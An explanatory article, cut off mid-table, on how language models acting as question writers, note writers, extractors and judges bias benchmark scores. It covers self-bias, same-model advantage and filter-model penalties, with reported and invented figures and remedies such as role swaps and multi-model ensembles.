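# How the choice of generator and extractor models biases language-model benchmark results, and how reporting across models controls it

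## How a pipeline of language models produces a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the results. Researchers use benchmarks to measure large language models, the programs that write the replies in chatbots such as ChatGPT. When every task has one short correct answer, ordinary code can do the scoring. But much of what people now want to measure involves paragraphs-long answers or long conversations, and few research groups can pay humans to write and grade all of it. Benchmark builders therefore use other language models for parts of the work. One may write the questions, another may play the user, and another may mark the answers.

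The final score therefore depends on every step of the pipeline. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this for tests of cybersecurity knowledge by writing a score as a series of nested functions. The dataset feeds the prompt, the prompt feeds the model, the model's output feeds a step that extracts and scores the answer, and a final rule combines the marks into one figure. A change in any layer can change that figure even when the model under test stays the same. When other language models fill some of those layers, a comparison between two systems can partly measure how well each system happens to fit those models.

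### One question, followed through the chain

Memory benchmarks, which test whether an assistant can use something a user said weeks earlier, are a useful example because they tend to use a language model at nearly every step. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 such questions. Its simulated user is designed to mention the relevant facts only in passing, for example by revealing the purchase of a new car while asking for help with car insurance.

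In an invented example, a user asks an assistant on 12 May to compare car insurance quotes and mentions having bought the car last month. Hundreds of messages about other things follow. In September the user asks, "In which month did I buy my car?" The correct answer is April.

The conversation goes first to a **generator**, which here means any model that writes material the evaluation depends on. In this case, it writes a file of short notes. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this. The model receives the newest pair of messages, the ten messages before that pair and a running summary of the conversation, and lists the facts worth keeping. For each fact, the system looks up the ten most similar notes on file. The model then decides whether to add a new note, extend an old one, delete one that the new fact contradicts, or leave the file unchanged.

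A generator that interprets the May exchange correctly writes "bought a car in April". Another might mistake the date of the message for the date of the purchase and write "bought a car in May". This is a hallucination, which means content a model adds that its source does not support. A generator might also omit the purchase and write only "is comparing car insurance". *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses "memory hallucination" for both faults. It helps to distinguish them because a response model may repeat an invented fact with confidence, while a missing fact leaves it to guess or say that it does not know.

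Generators also write test questions, reference answers (the answers that count as correct), text for a search engine to return, and the lines of a simulated user. In *LongMemEval*, a language model drafted questions and wrote both sides of the conversations that contain the evidence, and human experts then rewrote the questions and edited the conversations. A single benchmark can therefore use several generators, and the notes about the car may well be one model's summary of a dialogue that another model wrote.

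Next, a search step selects the notes that look relevant and passes them, with the question, to the **response model**, which writes the answer to be scored. Papers also call this model the reader, the answering model or the backbone. Its answer here is "You bought your car in April, shortly before you started comparing insurance quotes." In this set-up, the response model does not receive the original conversation, so it cannot recover a fact that is missing from the notes.

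An **extractor** then pulls the bare answer, "April", out of the reply. The extractor may be a language model or a small program, such as one that looks for a capital letter after the word "Answer". Some benchmarks use an extractor to break a long reply into separate claims so that each can be checked. Often there is no separate extractor. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the companies that build the models, gives the example of SimpleQA, a set of factual questions for which a second model both extracts and grades the answer. Extraction and generation can also overlap earlier in the pipeline. The note-writer in *Mem0* extracts facts from a conversation and so generates the text that the response model will read.

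The last model is the **judge**, which scores answers or chooses between them. It receives the question, the reference answer, and either the extracted answer or the full reply, and returns a mark. Chhikara and colleagues wanted a model for this because a program that counts shared words would give some wrong answers a high score. For example, "Alice was born in March" and "Alice is born in July" have most of their words in common. In the car example, the judge compares "April" with "April" and returns "correct". The benchmark score is the average of these marks over all the questions.

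That average does not show which stage caused an error. If the final answer had been "May", the judge would have marked it wrong whether the generator wrote down the wrong month, a later update overwrote the right one, or the response model misread a correct note. Chen and colleagues make this point about end-to-end scoring in general, and their remedy is a separate set of correct outputs for each stage.

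Benchmarks often give several of these jobs to one model. In the main comparison of *MEME* (2026), a test of six memory systems, GPT-4o writes both sides of the conversations that carry the basic facts and later judges the answers. The model gpt-4.1-mini does any language-model work inside the memory systems and also answers the questions. In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini is the judge, and GPT-6 Luna builds the memory and, like gpt-4.1-mini in *MEME*, answers from notes it wrote itself.

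### Ranking models and testing methods

People run these pipelines to rank models or to test a method, such as a new way of organising notes. To rank models, the evaluator keeps the notes, extractor and judge fixed and runs the pipeline with each response model in turn. When testing a method, the evaluator keeps the response model fixed and compares the new method with a baseline, such as a plain search through the raw conversation.

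NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network spanning nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators first settle the purpose of the evaluation. It recommends using the same scoring criteria and graders throughout, but standardising prompts and settings only as strictly as the purpose requires. Similarly, Epoch AI says that for tests in which a model works with tools, a standard scaffold (the software that operates the model) is usually enough for comparing models, but finding out what the best systems can do requires leading products such as Claude Code.

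The same helper model can invalidate one use of a benchmark and barely affect another, depending on the benchmark's purpose. If the generator takes poor notes, every response model reads the same ones, so all the scores fall but the ranking may well stay the same. A test of the note-taking method is much less reliable, because the baseline searches the raw conversation and needs no notes. The weak generator therefore lowers only the method's score, making a good method look useless.

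Suppose instead that the judge scores text from response model A too high. In a ranking, A moves up. In a test of a method where A produces the answers on both sides of the comparison, the bias raises both scores by roughly the same amount and mostly disappears when one is subtracted from the other. Keeping one grader throughout, as NAAIMES advises, holds the standard constant but does not make it neutral, and the scoring can still be unfair when the grader is one of the models being compared or a close relative of one.

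Generators raise the same problem. *RankJudge* (2026) tests 21 models on how well they judge conversations written by a language model, and that writer can also be one of the models tested. GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations in the published version. To see how much that choice mattered, the researchers produced a second set with Claude Opus 4.7 and kept everything else the same, a check called a role swap.

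### The score as a function

It helps to write the chain down. Let M be the method, and let G, R, E and J be the models that serve as generator, response model, extractor and judge. Then the score is

S(M; G, R, E, J) = average over all questions of J(q, y, E(R(q, M(G, D, q))))

From the inside of the expression outward, D is the conversation and q is the question. M(G, D, q) is the set of notes that method M supplies for that question when G writes them. R turns the question and the notes into a reply, E extracts the answer from the reply, and J compares that answer with the reference answer y and returns 1 or 0. The result also depends on the prompts, the search program and the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is), but the expression omits them because they stay fixed in what follows. If a language model also wrote q, y or D, the expression must include that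 model separately.

**Method gain** is the score with a method minus the score with a baseline, with the same models in every other role:

gain(G, R, E, J) = S(M; G, R, E, J) − S(B; G, R, E, J)

where B is the baseline. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rosetta Memory*, use a quantity of this kind to train a memory system. For each language model they take the result with their system and subtract the result with a naive memory, one that stores every entry unprocessed and pastes the whole store into the prompt. The purpose is to stop a strong model from making a memory system look good merely by being strong.

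The subtraction removes only what the models contribute equally to both sides, which is why G, R, E and J still stand in the brackets after "gain". Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, sets up an equation for scores of this sort. It starts from an overall mean and adds separate contributions from the test item, the prompt wording, the temperature and the model. It then adds terms for pairs of these acting together, such as one model having trouble with one particular wording. In this equation, a model's general strength is a single term that cancels out of a method gain, but a term that pairs the model with the method does not cancel. The equation has one variable for the model, which can be a judge or the model under test. A pipeline with four roles needs a variable for each role, and pair terms between the roles.

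### Same-model advantage, with invented numbers

One of those pair terms is the **same-model advantage**, the average score when one model fills both roles minus the average when different models fill them. Yang and colleagues measure it for memory by having each of seven models write notes and having all seven answer from each model's notes. This gives a grid of 49 scores. They compare the average along the diagonal, where the writer and reader are the same model, with the average of the other cells.

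Two models are enough to show the arithmetic. Every number in this table is invented.

| Invented scores (% correct) | Model A answers | Model B answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model A writes the notes | 64 | 70 |
| Model B writes the notes | 50 | 68 |

The matched cells (64 and 68) average 66, and the mismatched cells (70 and 50) average 60. The same-model advantage is therefore 6 points, even though a mismatched pair has the highest score in the table.

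There is no contradiction in that, as the recipe behind the numbers shows. Every cell starts at 50. Model A takes better notes, so its row gains 8 points. Model B is better at answering, so its column gains 12. A cell in which one model does both jobs gains another 6. Write w(A) and w(B) for what each model adds as a writer, r(A) and r(B) for what each adds as a reader, and s for the bonus when they match. Then:

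matched average = 50 + [w(A) + w(B)]/2 + [r(A) + r(B)]/2 + s

mismatched average = 50 + [w(A) + w(B)]/2 + [r(A) + r(B)]/2

Each model writes once and reads once in each average. Its general strength therefore adds the same amount to both averages, and subtracting one from the other leaves s, which is 6. The same holds for the larger grid, where each of the seven models writes the notes in one seventh of the matched cells and one seventh of the mismatched cells.

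The cancellation works only with the full grid. Suppose a researcher skips the run in which B writes and A answers. The matched average is still 66, but the only remaining mismatched score is 70, so the advantage becomes minus 4. The sign flips because B, the stronger reader, now does all the answering on the mismatched side.

The subtraction also assumes that the strengths simply add up. If B wrote long, intricate notes that only a strong reader could use, B would do well on them because it is a strong reader, but the subtraction would still count this as a same-model advantage. A third model that reads as well as B would help distinguish the two explanations. An average same-model advantage of 6 can also result from an advantage of 12 for one model and none for the other.

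The main comparisons in *MEME* and *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* use matched cells wherever a language model writes the notes. These comparisons test competing note-taking methods under the same arrangement, but the scores include any same-model advantage, which can't be removed using the matched cells alone.

### How a choice of model gets into the score

An **artefact** is a score difference produced by the models in the pipeline rather than by what the benchmark is meant to measure. Whether a difference is an artefact depends on the claim being made. If a company will always use the same model to write notes and to read them, it can treat a 6-point same-model advantage as real performance. The same 6 points are an artefact if a paper claims that its notes are better for any reader.

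Artefacts can enter a benchmark score in several ways. Familiar style raises the score when a response model makes better use of notes or questions that resemble its own output in wording and layout. Repeated mistakes raise it when the same model, or two closely related ones, make the same error in the reference answer and the reply, so the judge marks the error correct. Hallucinated or lost content usually lowers it, since a response model has little chance of answering "April" if the notes give "May" or omit the purchase. Answer format lowers it when an extractor set up for one layout misses a correct answer given in another. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own model's text higher than its quality warrants, raises the marks of response models that share the judge's origin.

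## Models that write the test questions

Suppose a company ranks ten language models on a test that one of them wrote. That model can score higher than it should, even though it keeps no memory of writing the questions. Asked for a hundred mathematics problems, a model tends to produce kinds that were common in its training data, which it probably solves well. It also phrases them in a familiar style. It usually has to supply the correct answers too, and if it gets one wrong, it may well make the same mistake when it takes the test and be marked correct.

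### Errors in the answer key

In a hypothetical example, a model writes 100 questions and an answer key, and 10 of the answers in the key (the labels) are wrong. When the model takes its own test, it repeats its error on 8 of those 10 questions and gains 8 undeserved points. A second model makes the same error on 2 of them and gains 2. The first model gives the true answer to 1 of the 10 mislabelled questions, and the second gives it to 6. Both models answer 70 of the other 90 questions correctly.

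| Invented scores out of 100 | Author model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to the 90 well-labelled questions | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong answers that match the faulty key | 8 | 2 |
| **Score with the faulty key** | **78** | **72** |
| True answers to the 10 mislabelled questions | 1 | 6 |
| **Score with a corrected key** | **71** | **76** |

The faulty key turns the author model's 5-point deficit into a 6-point lead. The author model gains 7 points from the errors in the key. The rival loses 4 because the key marks six of its correct answers wrong and only two of its wrong answers correct.

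Models vary widely in how often they choose the same answer twice. In *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (2024), models wrote commonsense questions with two possible answers, marked one as more plausible, and later answered their own questions. Two weak models, BLOOM-7B and Falcon-7B, picked the answer they had marked only slightly more often than chance, while Llama 2 70B picked it about 86% of the time. These figures cover all the questions, not just the mislabelled ones, but they show that a model doesn't necessarily score high on a test it wrote.

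There is still an advantage on average, and Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, give a short proof of it. For a single question, let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives the answer y. If model i supplies the key and then takes the test, the chance that its two answers match is the sum of pᵢ(y)² over all possible answers. Take the average of this over T models, and subtract the average over every pairing of a labelling model with an answering model. What remains is

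(1/2T²) × the sum over all i, j and y of [pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y)]²

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so models match their own labels at least as often as they match labels in general. The advantage is larger when the models' answers differ more.

A group of models scores higher on average when each is graded against its own answer key, but a single model can score higher against another model's key. Suppose model A gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, while model B is always right. A matches its own key 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) and B's key 60% of the time. B always matches its own key, so the two models average 76% on their own keys, compared with 68% over all four pairings of model and key.

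### Measuring the bias against human-written tests

A model that scores 80% on its own test and 60% on a human-written one may simply have written an easier test. Yuan and colleagues deal with this by dividing each score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test:

relative performance of M = score of M ÷ average score of the reference models

bias of M on G's test = relative performance of M on G's test − relative performance of M on a human-written test

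When M and G are the same model, the second quantity is its **self-bias**. In the invented example, where the two models form the reference group, the relative performance of the model that wrote the questions is 78/75 = 1.04 with the faulty key and 71/73.5 = 0.97 with the corrected one. The difference, about 0.07, is its self-bias.

To measure self-bias, seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote one test in mathematics and one in language understanding. The human-made tests used for comparison were MATH and MMLU-Pro. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. The mathematics figure means that a model whose MATH score would equal the group's average scores about 10% above average on its own test, or about 6 percentage points if the group averages 60%.

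Some models had a negative bias on most of the model-written tests. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to contamination, meaning that the models had probably seen the human-made tests during training. Contamination raises a model's score on the human-made test, and the bias formula subtracts that score. A statistical check found signs of contamination in two of the seven models for MATH and four for MMLU-Pro.

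This makes the figure for any single model unreliable, but it should not affect the average. The same seven models served as the reference group, so their relative scores on any test must average 1, however much one of them has memorised. An average gain of 0.103 for the model that wrote the test therefore lowers the other six by about 0.017 each, on average.

To find out where the bias comes from, the researchers changed one ingredient of a test at a time.

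| Source of self-bias | What the test consisted of | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Human-written questions, labels from the model | 0.0921 | 0.0545 |
| Question domain | The model's questions, reworded and labelled by o3-mini | 0.0247 | 0.0077 |
| Language style | Human-written questions reworded by the model, human labels | 0.0205 | 0.0061 |
| Sum of the three | | 0.1373 | 0.0683 |
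| Self-bias measured directly | The model's own questions and labels | 0.1032 | 0.0575 |

Wrong labels are the largest source by a wide margin. Yuan and colleagues report that they contribute 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, but these are shares of the sum of the three parts, which exceeds the measured self-bias by about a third in mathematics and a fifth in language understanding. Each part comes from a separate experiment, and the effects may overlap. Models may also mislabel problems from MATH more often than problems they wrote themselves, which would make the wrong-label figure too high for a real model-written test.

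The definition of the question-domain figure calls for humans to reword and label the model's questions. That would have been impractical for so many tests, so OpenAI's o3-mini did this instead. If o3-mini makes some of the same mistakes as the models under test, the figure also includes part of the wrong-label effect. Two of the seven models tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, are also from OpenAI.

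### Tests without an answer key

Correcting the labels would not remove the problem entirely, because a similar bias appears in translation, where no single answer is correct. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts per language direction, then translate the texts from all three models. In the main experiment, the model that wrote a text also scored its translations. Most of the work covers translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, for which models have relatively little training data.

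The measure uses ranks, because the scoring methods have different scales:

bias of M = rank of M on its own benchmark − average rank of M on the other models' benchmarks

Rank 1 is the best, so a negative number means that a model places itself higher than its peers place it. These are the average ranks for translation into English:

| Translating model | Gemini's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
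|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **1.222** | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | **1.222** | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | **1.123** |

Each model ranks first on the benchmark it made, so a buyer who used only one of these benchmarks to choose a translator would choose the model that made it. Gemini's bias is 1.222 minus the average of 1.509 and 1.457, or −0.261. The same calculation gives −0.294 for GPT-4.1 and −0.550 for Claude. In the results for individual languages, the only exception is Gemini on Kurdish, where the bias is almost exactly zero.

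These figures combine the effects of writing the test texts and judging the translations, since a model acting as judge can also favour its own translations. To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues kept the model-written texts but scored the translations with MetricX-QE, a translation-scoring program unrelated to the three models.

| Bias in translation into English | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
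|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Model writes the texts and judges | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

About four fifths of GPT-4.1's bias comes from writing the texts, compared with only about a sixth of Claude's. An independent judge would therefore remove most of Claude's bias but very little of GPT-4.1's.

A model that writes test texts can raise its own score by avoiding texts it cannot translate. The prompt in the main experiment asked for a text and a reference translation together, and the models translated these texts better than texts they wrote without a reference translation. But the bias remained when the prompt did not ask for a translation. In Bemba, it was still −0.515 for Gemini, −0.253 for GPT-4.1 and −0.763 for Claude when the models also judged.

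Xu and colleagues favour the explanation that models write repetitively in languages they handle poorly, each in its own way. In one of Gemini's Aymara texts about mobile phones, a single word recurs dozens of times. Gemini's translation omits the repetition and ends with a normal sentence. Of Gemini's 400 Aymara and Bemba texts, 89 had this fault, compared with 23 of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. But the direct evidence that Gemini translates its own faulty texts better than other models do is weak. The published percentages imply that the repetition survived in 77 of Gemini's 89 translations of these texts, 81 of GPT-4.1's and 84 of Claude's.

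A filtering experiment provides better support. From each model's 200 texts, the researchers picked the 50 most similar to the model's other texts and the 50 least similar (the varied set). With MetricX-QE as the scorer, the bias in the varied set was smaller for all three models, going from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini, from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT-4.1, and from −0.205 to +0.045 for Claude. When the models themselves were the judges, GPT-4.1 no longer showed a significant improvement.

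The bias shrinks in languages with plenty of training data. When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, it stayed within about 0.15 of zero. One reason is that all three models write varied English, so their texts contain fewer quirks that only the model that wrote them handles well. Another is that scores in a language pair like Chinese to English all fall between 5.5 and 6 on a six-point scale, which leaves almost no room for a bias to show. A harder test in the same languages might reveal one. In another experiment with general chatbot prompts, GPT-4.1's bias was about −0.2 in English, Korean and Bemba alike, so ample training data didn't help every model.

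Peer consensus is also an imperfect standard, especially with only two peers. Suppose that A is the best of three models, B is second and C is third. A's benchmark gives that order. B's benchmark puts B first and A second, and C's puts C first and A second. A ranks itself first and its peers rank it second on average, so the formula gives A a bias of −1 even though A's ranking is correct. The error arises because each peer ranks itself above A. For this reason, Xu and colleagues describe their measure as relative self-preference. Yuan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing with human-made tests, but this exposes their method to the contamination problem.

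### Leaving the author out of the ranking

*RankJudge* gives more direct evidence of how writing the test affects a model's rank, because it swaps the model that writes it. The 21 models had to find a planted flaw in one of two conversations. GPT-5.5 ranked second on the conversations it wrote and seventh on those by Claude Opus 4.7, while Opus 4.7 ranked eleventh on GPT-5.5's conversations and third on its own. These shifts are substantial on the published rating scale, where about 200 points separate second place from seventh and slightly more separate third from eleventh, out of a total range of nearly 1,200.

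The other 19 models ranked in nearly the same order on both versions. Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they are identical, was 0.917 for all 21 models and 0.979 without the two that wrote the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote neither set, ranked first on both.

The second set has only 107 usable pairs of conversations, against 652 in the first, and no human checked it, so some of the movement may be noise. *RankJudge* also doesn't make it entirely clear which model did the quality control. It names GPT-5.5 as both writer and verifier of the published set and describes the second run as changing only the writer, which implies that GPT-5.5 checked both. If so, the change of writer alone accounts for GPT-5.5's fall.

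A benchmark written by one model can still give a usable ranking of the others. Xu and colleagues' three models each benchmarked three weaker open-weight models in Bemba, and all three benchmarks put Gemma 3 27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3-32B third. So a publisher can leave the model that wrote the benchmark out of the table, or include it and take its result from a test that another model wrote.

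Dropping the author model from the ranking only partly solves the problem. Closely related models may share its tendencies, and the *RankJudge* ranking without GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 still includes GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A correlation of 0.979 suggests that any benefit to these related models is small, but a correlation over 19 models can be that high even if one of them shifts by two or three places. Exclusion also doesn't help readers who mainly want to know how the author model compares with its competitors, and the author model is often the strongest one available.

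### Questions kept because a model failed them

Helping to make a test can also lower a model's score. Strong models often answer most of a benchmark's draft questions correctly, which makes the models hard to tell apart. A common fix is to run a strong model on the drafts and keep only the questions it gets wrong.

Suppose the filter model answers 60 of 100 draft questions correctly, and the benchmark's builders keep only the 40 it got wrong. If they score it on those same answers, it gets zero. Another model of equal ability, whose mistakes are unrelated, would answer about 60% of the 40 correctly. A model's answers vary between runs, so the filter model will usually score above zero on a new run, but it will still be at a disadvantage.

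In an early analysis of this bias, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four existing test sets with each of 18 models in turn. For each model, they removed the questions that simple classifiers could answer from its internal representations. The filtered sets were harder for nearly every model, but a model that shared its pretrained base with the filter usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The order of the remaining models was also unstable. On one set, the strongest filter pushed every score below 45%, where guessing gives about 33%, so a few more right or wrong answers could change the ranking.

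Spreading the filtering over a panel of models reduces the penalty. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) considers benchmarks that keep a question only if few enough panel members solve it. A member's vote matters only when the other members' votes leave the question on the borderline, and the benchmark then keeps the question only if that member fails it. The vote therefore cannot raise the member's own score, provided that the same answers are used for filtering and scoring.

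The penalty was smaller with larger panels. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, a panel member lost 4.07 percentage points with a panel of 8 and 0.39 with a panel of 96. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, a member lost 6.48 points with a panel of 8 and 1.03 with a panel of 64.

Some of the penalty extends beyond the answers used in the vote. With an eight-model panel on BigCodeBench, panel members still lost 1.24 points when they answered the tasks in a different prompt format. Models outside the panel scored 0.66 points lower when half of the panel came from their own family than when the panel was more varied. The effect also appears in MMLU-Pro, a published benchmark that excludes questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Li had data for five of the eight. On the questions taken from MMLU, these five scored 1.68 points lower than comparable models, after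 adjusting for overall scores. Individually, Llama 2 13B scored 5.36 points lower than expected, while Yi-6B scored about a point higher.

Human experts wrote the questions for FrontierScience, OpenAI's difficult science benchmark, then tried them on OpenAI's internal models and discarded or changed those that the models answered well. In *FrontierScience*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) expect this selection to bias the results against those models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 still came first on the olympiad questions, scoring 77% to Gemini 3 Pro's 76%. If GPT-5.2 has the same weak spots as the internal models, its one-point lead understates its advantage by an amount that can't be determined without the discarded questions.

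Filtering also concentrates wrong labels, because a model that gives the true answer to a mislabelled question appears to have failed it. If another 100 draft questions include 10 with wrong labels, and the filter model answers 80% of the well-labelled questions correctly and never matches a wrong label, the builders keep 18 of the 90 good questions and all 10 bad ones. The share of mislabelled questions rises from a tenth to more than a third. Phang and colleagues saw signs of this in real data, where stronger filters left more of the questions on which human annotators had disagreed. *SABRE* (2026) builds image questions, keeps only those that one chosen model gets wrong, and requires a human to verify every question that remains.

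Some benchmark builders choose filter models from several companies. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) started with 599 draft tasks and kept the groups of tasks with the lowest average scores from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This spreads the penalty over three leading competitors and makes the comparison among them fairer, but a fourth company's model would still have an edge over all three. Li recommends naming the filter models and reporting their scores separately from those of other models, much as a careful publisher would do for a model that wrote the questions.

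### Several writers for one test

If leaving models out is not an option, the alternative is to share the writing among them. Yuan and colleagues combine four measures of this kind. The first three work on individual questions:

- **Pooled topics.** Every writer proposes topics and other attributes for the questions, such as the number of reasoning steps. Each writer then merges the proposals into one list and writes its questions from that.
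- **Cross-paraphrasing.** A randomly chosen model from the group rewords each question without changing its meaning.
- **Label checks.** All the writers answer each question, and the original writer reconsiders its label after reading their answers and reasoning.

The fourth measure combines the questions from all the writer models into a single test, or ensemble. It starts by giving each writer an equal share and calculating every model's score on the combined test. It then gives a larger share to writers whose questions produce scores that correlate more closely with the combined scores. It recalculates the scores and shares until the shares stabilize.

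The table shows the effect of each measure in the same two subjects. The starting values differ from 0.103 and 0.058 because these runs drew random groups of writers and reference models from a larger pool. The last column gives the correlation between models' scores on the generated mathematics test and on MATH.

| Measures applied | Self-bias, mathematics | Self-bias, language understanding | Correlation with MATH |
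|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1205 | 0.0802 | 0.786 |
| Pooled topics only | 0.1179 | 0.0748 | 0.789 |
| Cross-paraphrasing only | 0.1074 | 0.0759 | 0.795 |
| Label checks only | 0.1109 | 0.0583 | 0.830 |
| All three | 0.1002 | 0.0517 | 0.837 |
| All three, equal-share ensemble | 0.0218 | 0.0076 | 0.922 |
| All three, weighted ensemble | 0.0140 | 0.0011 | 0.939 |

Together, the question-level measures remove only about a sixth of the bias in mathematics and a third in language understanding. Label checks are the most disappointing, because wrong labels were by far the largest source of bias and the checks raised the proportion of correct labels only from 87.7% to 89.2%, by o3-mini's estimate.

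Mixing questions written by different models reduces self-bias the most, mainly through dilution. When three models each write a third of the questions, a self-bias of 0.100 should fall to about 0.033, and the measured value was 0.031. With seven models, dilution alone predicts 0.014, and the measured value was 0.008. The extra reduction probably comes from models scoring slightly lower on one another's questions.

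Over three subjects and two methods of writing questions, the full procedure cut the average self-bias from 0.113 to about 0.01 and raised the correlation with human-made tests from 0.655 to 0.833. The rise in correlation is better evidence that the rankings improved, because positive and negative biases cancel in an average. An ensemble that raised one model's score by 0.05 and lowered another's by 0.05 would have an average self-bias of zero but would still rank the two wrongly. The full procedure used about 30% more tokens (the units of text that models process and companies charge for).

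Weighting adds little when the group is small. With three writers, self-bias was 0.030 with weights and 0.031 without; with seven, it was 0.005 with weights and 0.008 without. The procedure sets each writer's weight by its agreement with the others, which is hard to estimate from three writers. It also lowers the weight of a writer that is right when the rest are wrong, and no weighting can remove an error that all the writers make. For a team with only three models, equal weights are simpler and work about as well.

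## Notes and memories that one model writes and another reads

In a memory system, the response model reads another model's text as it answers, so its score depends on how well it can use that text. A model that writes test questions, by contrast, finishes before any other model takes the test. Studies of memory systems often call the generator the writer and the response model the reader.

*ContextFact* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind and tests it on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long, multi-session conversations that average about 20,000 tokens each. In the simpler of the system's two versions, the search step looks for notes similar to the question in wording or meaning and passes the ten best matches, about 1,150 tokens in total, to the reader.

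### What the writer decides

The model that writes the notes has to choose what to keep. To see how much the notes lose, Huang and colleagues removed the search step and gave one reader, Qwen3.5-27B, the full set of notes from each of seven other memory systems. On questions that need only one fact, the reader did worse with each set than with the raw conversation. Since there was no search step, the note-writing must have dropped details or made them harder to use.

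The wording of notes affects the reading model's answers even when the notes contain the necessary facts. In one LoCoMo conversation, a man named John calls West County his "old area" and mentions in a later session that his old area has flooded. The reading model received these facts in separate notes and gave the location of the flood as "John's old area". It answered "West County" once the system added a note that connected West County with the flood.

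The model that writes the notes also has to turn phrases such as "next month" into dates, and it can get them wrong. In notes on a session held on 14 August 2023, GPT-4.1-mini recorded "next month" as August instead of September. When a rule-based program worked out the dates before the writing model received the conversation, accuracy on questions about time rose from 84.7% to 88.5% with Qwen3.5-27B.

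Writer models differ in these choices. Yang and colleagues gave several models the same partly solved question, asked each to write the next note, and had one fixed reader model answer from each note. The questions came from HotpotQA, which asks about facts spread over several Wikipedia articles. The reader's answers disagreed on 39% of the questions with two writers and on 65% with seven. Some of that rise is automatic, because each extra writer adds another chance for disagreement. Some disagreement would probably also appear if one model wrote all the notes, since its output varies between runs.

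### A large same-model advantage with raw notes

Yang and colleagues ran their grid of seven writers and seven readers on 34 questions from HotpotQA and 34 from 2WikiMultihopQA, a similar test. Each writer received the question and some retrieved paragraphs and had to record the useful evidence without stating the answer.

The researchers scored the readers' answers with token-level F1, which counts the words that a reply shares with the reference answer:

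precision = shared words ÷ words in the reply

recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the reference answer is "Darwin's Nightmare" and the reply is "Darwin's Nightmare by Hubert Sauper", precision is 2/5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.57, or 57 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. A correct but wordy reply loses points, so an average F1 of 57 does not mean that 57% of the answers were right.

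With unmodified notes, models scored 13.7 points higher on HotpotQA and 25.9 points higher on 2WikiMultihopQA when they read their own notes rather than another model's. The average score over all pairs was 29.7 on HotpotQA and 38.8 on 2WikiMultihopQA. If that average covers all 49 pairs, including same-model pairs, models scored about 41 with their own notes and 28 with other models' notes on HotpotQA, and about 61 and 35 on 2WikiMultihopQA.

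One of the published notes suggests why another model might struggle. The question is which of two films has the younger director. In its note, GPT-5.4-mini gives one director's birth year and writes that the other is missing and needs to be looked up. This is a reminder to itself in the middle of a task, and it's of little use to a model that has to answer from the note.

Yang and colleagues propose Rosetta Memory, which rewrites such notes with two small language models. The first turns the note into a plain statement of the evidence, and the second adapts that statement to the model that will read it, using a short profile of that model's family, size and preferred reading style. For the film question, GPT-5.4-nano gets a terse list of films, directors and years, a Claude model gets instructions for comparing the years, and a Gemini model gets a table. To train the rewriters, the researchers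 ran many attempts at each question with a mix of models and had the rewriters imitate the most successful 30%.

Rewriting reduced the same-model advantage to −0.4 and −0.2 points. It also raised the average over all pairs to 57.3 and 75.1, well above what models had scored with their own raw notes, so the rewriters do more than translate between models. In the film example, they also had access to the retrieved paragraphs and filled in the missing birth year. If they had the same access for every pair, part of the improvement comes from restoring facts the writers had left out.

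The raw-note figures also warrant caution. They are based on 34 questions per dataset and have no error bars, and the researchers chose dissimilar models to make any mismatch visible.

### Two larger tests that find almost none

*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* presents SoMem, a system that keeps its notes in linked documents. Each statement in a document points to the original messages it came from, and the reader can search the documents and open those messages before answering. Three models wrote notes on the LoCoMo conversations, and four models answered the same 1,540 questions from each set of notes. GPT-4o-mini marked every answer right or wrong.

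| Accuracy on LoCoMo (%) | GPT-5.6 Luna answers | Gemini 3 Flash answers | DeepSeek V4 Flash answers | Qwen 3.8 Flash answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna writes | **92.34** | 92.79 | 93.18 | 93.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash writes | 91.95 | **91.17** | 93.12 | 91.23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash writes | 92.01 | 92.86 | **92.73** | 90.13 |

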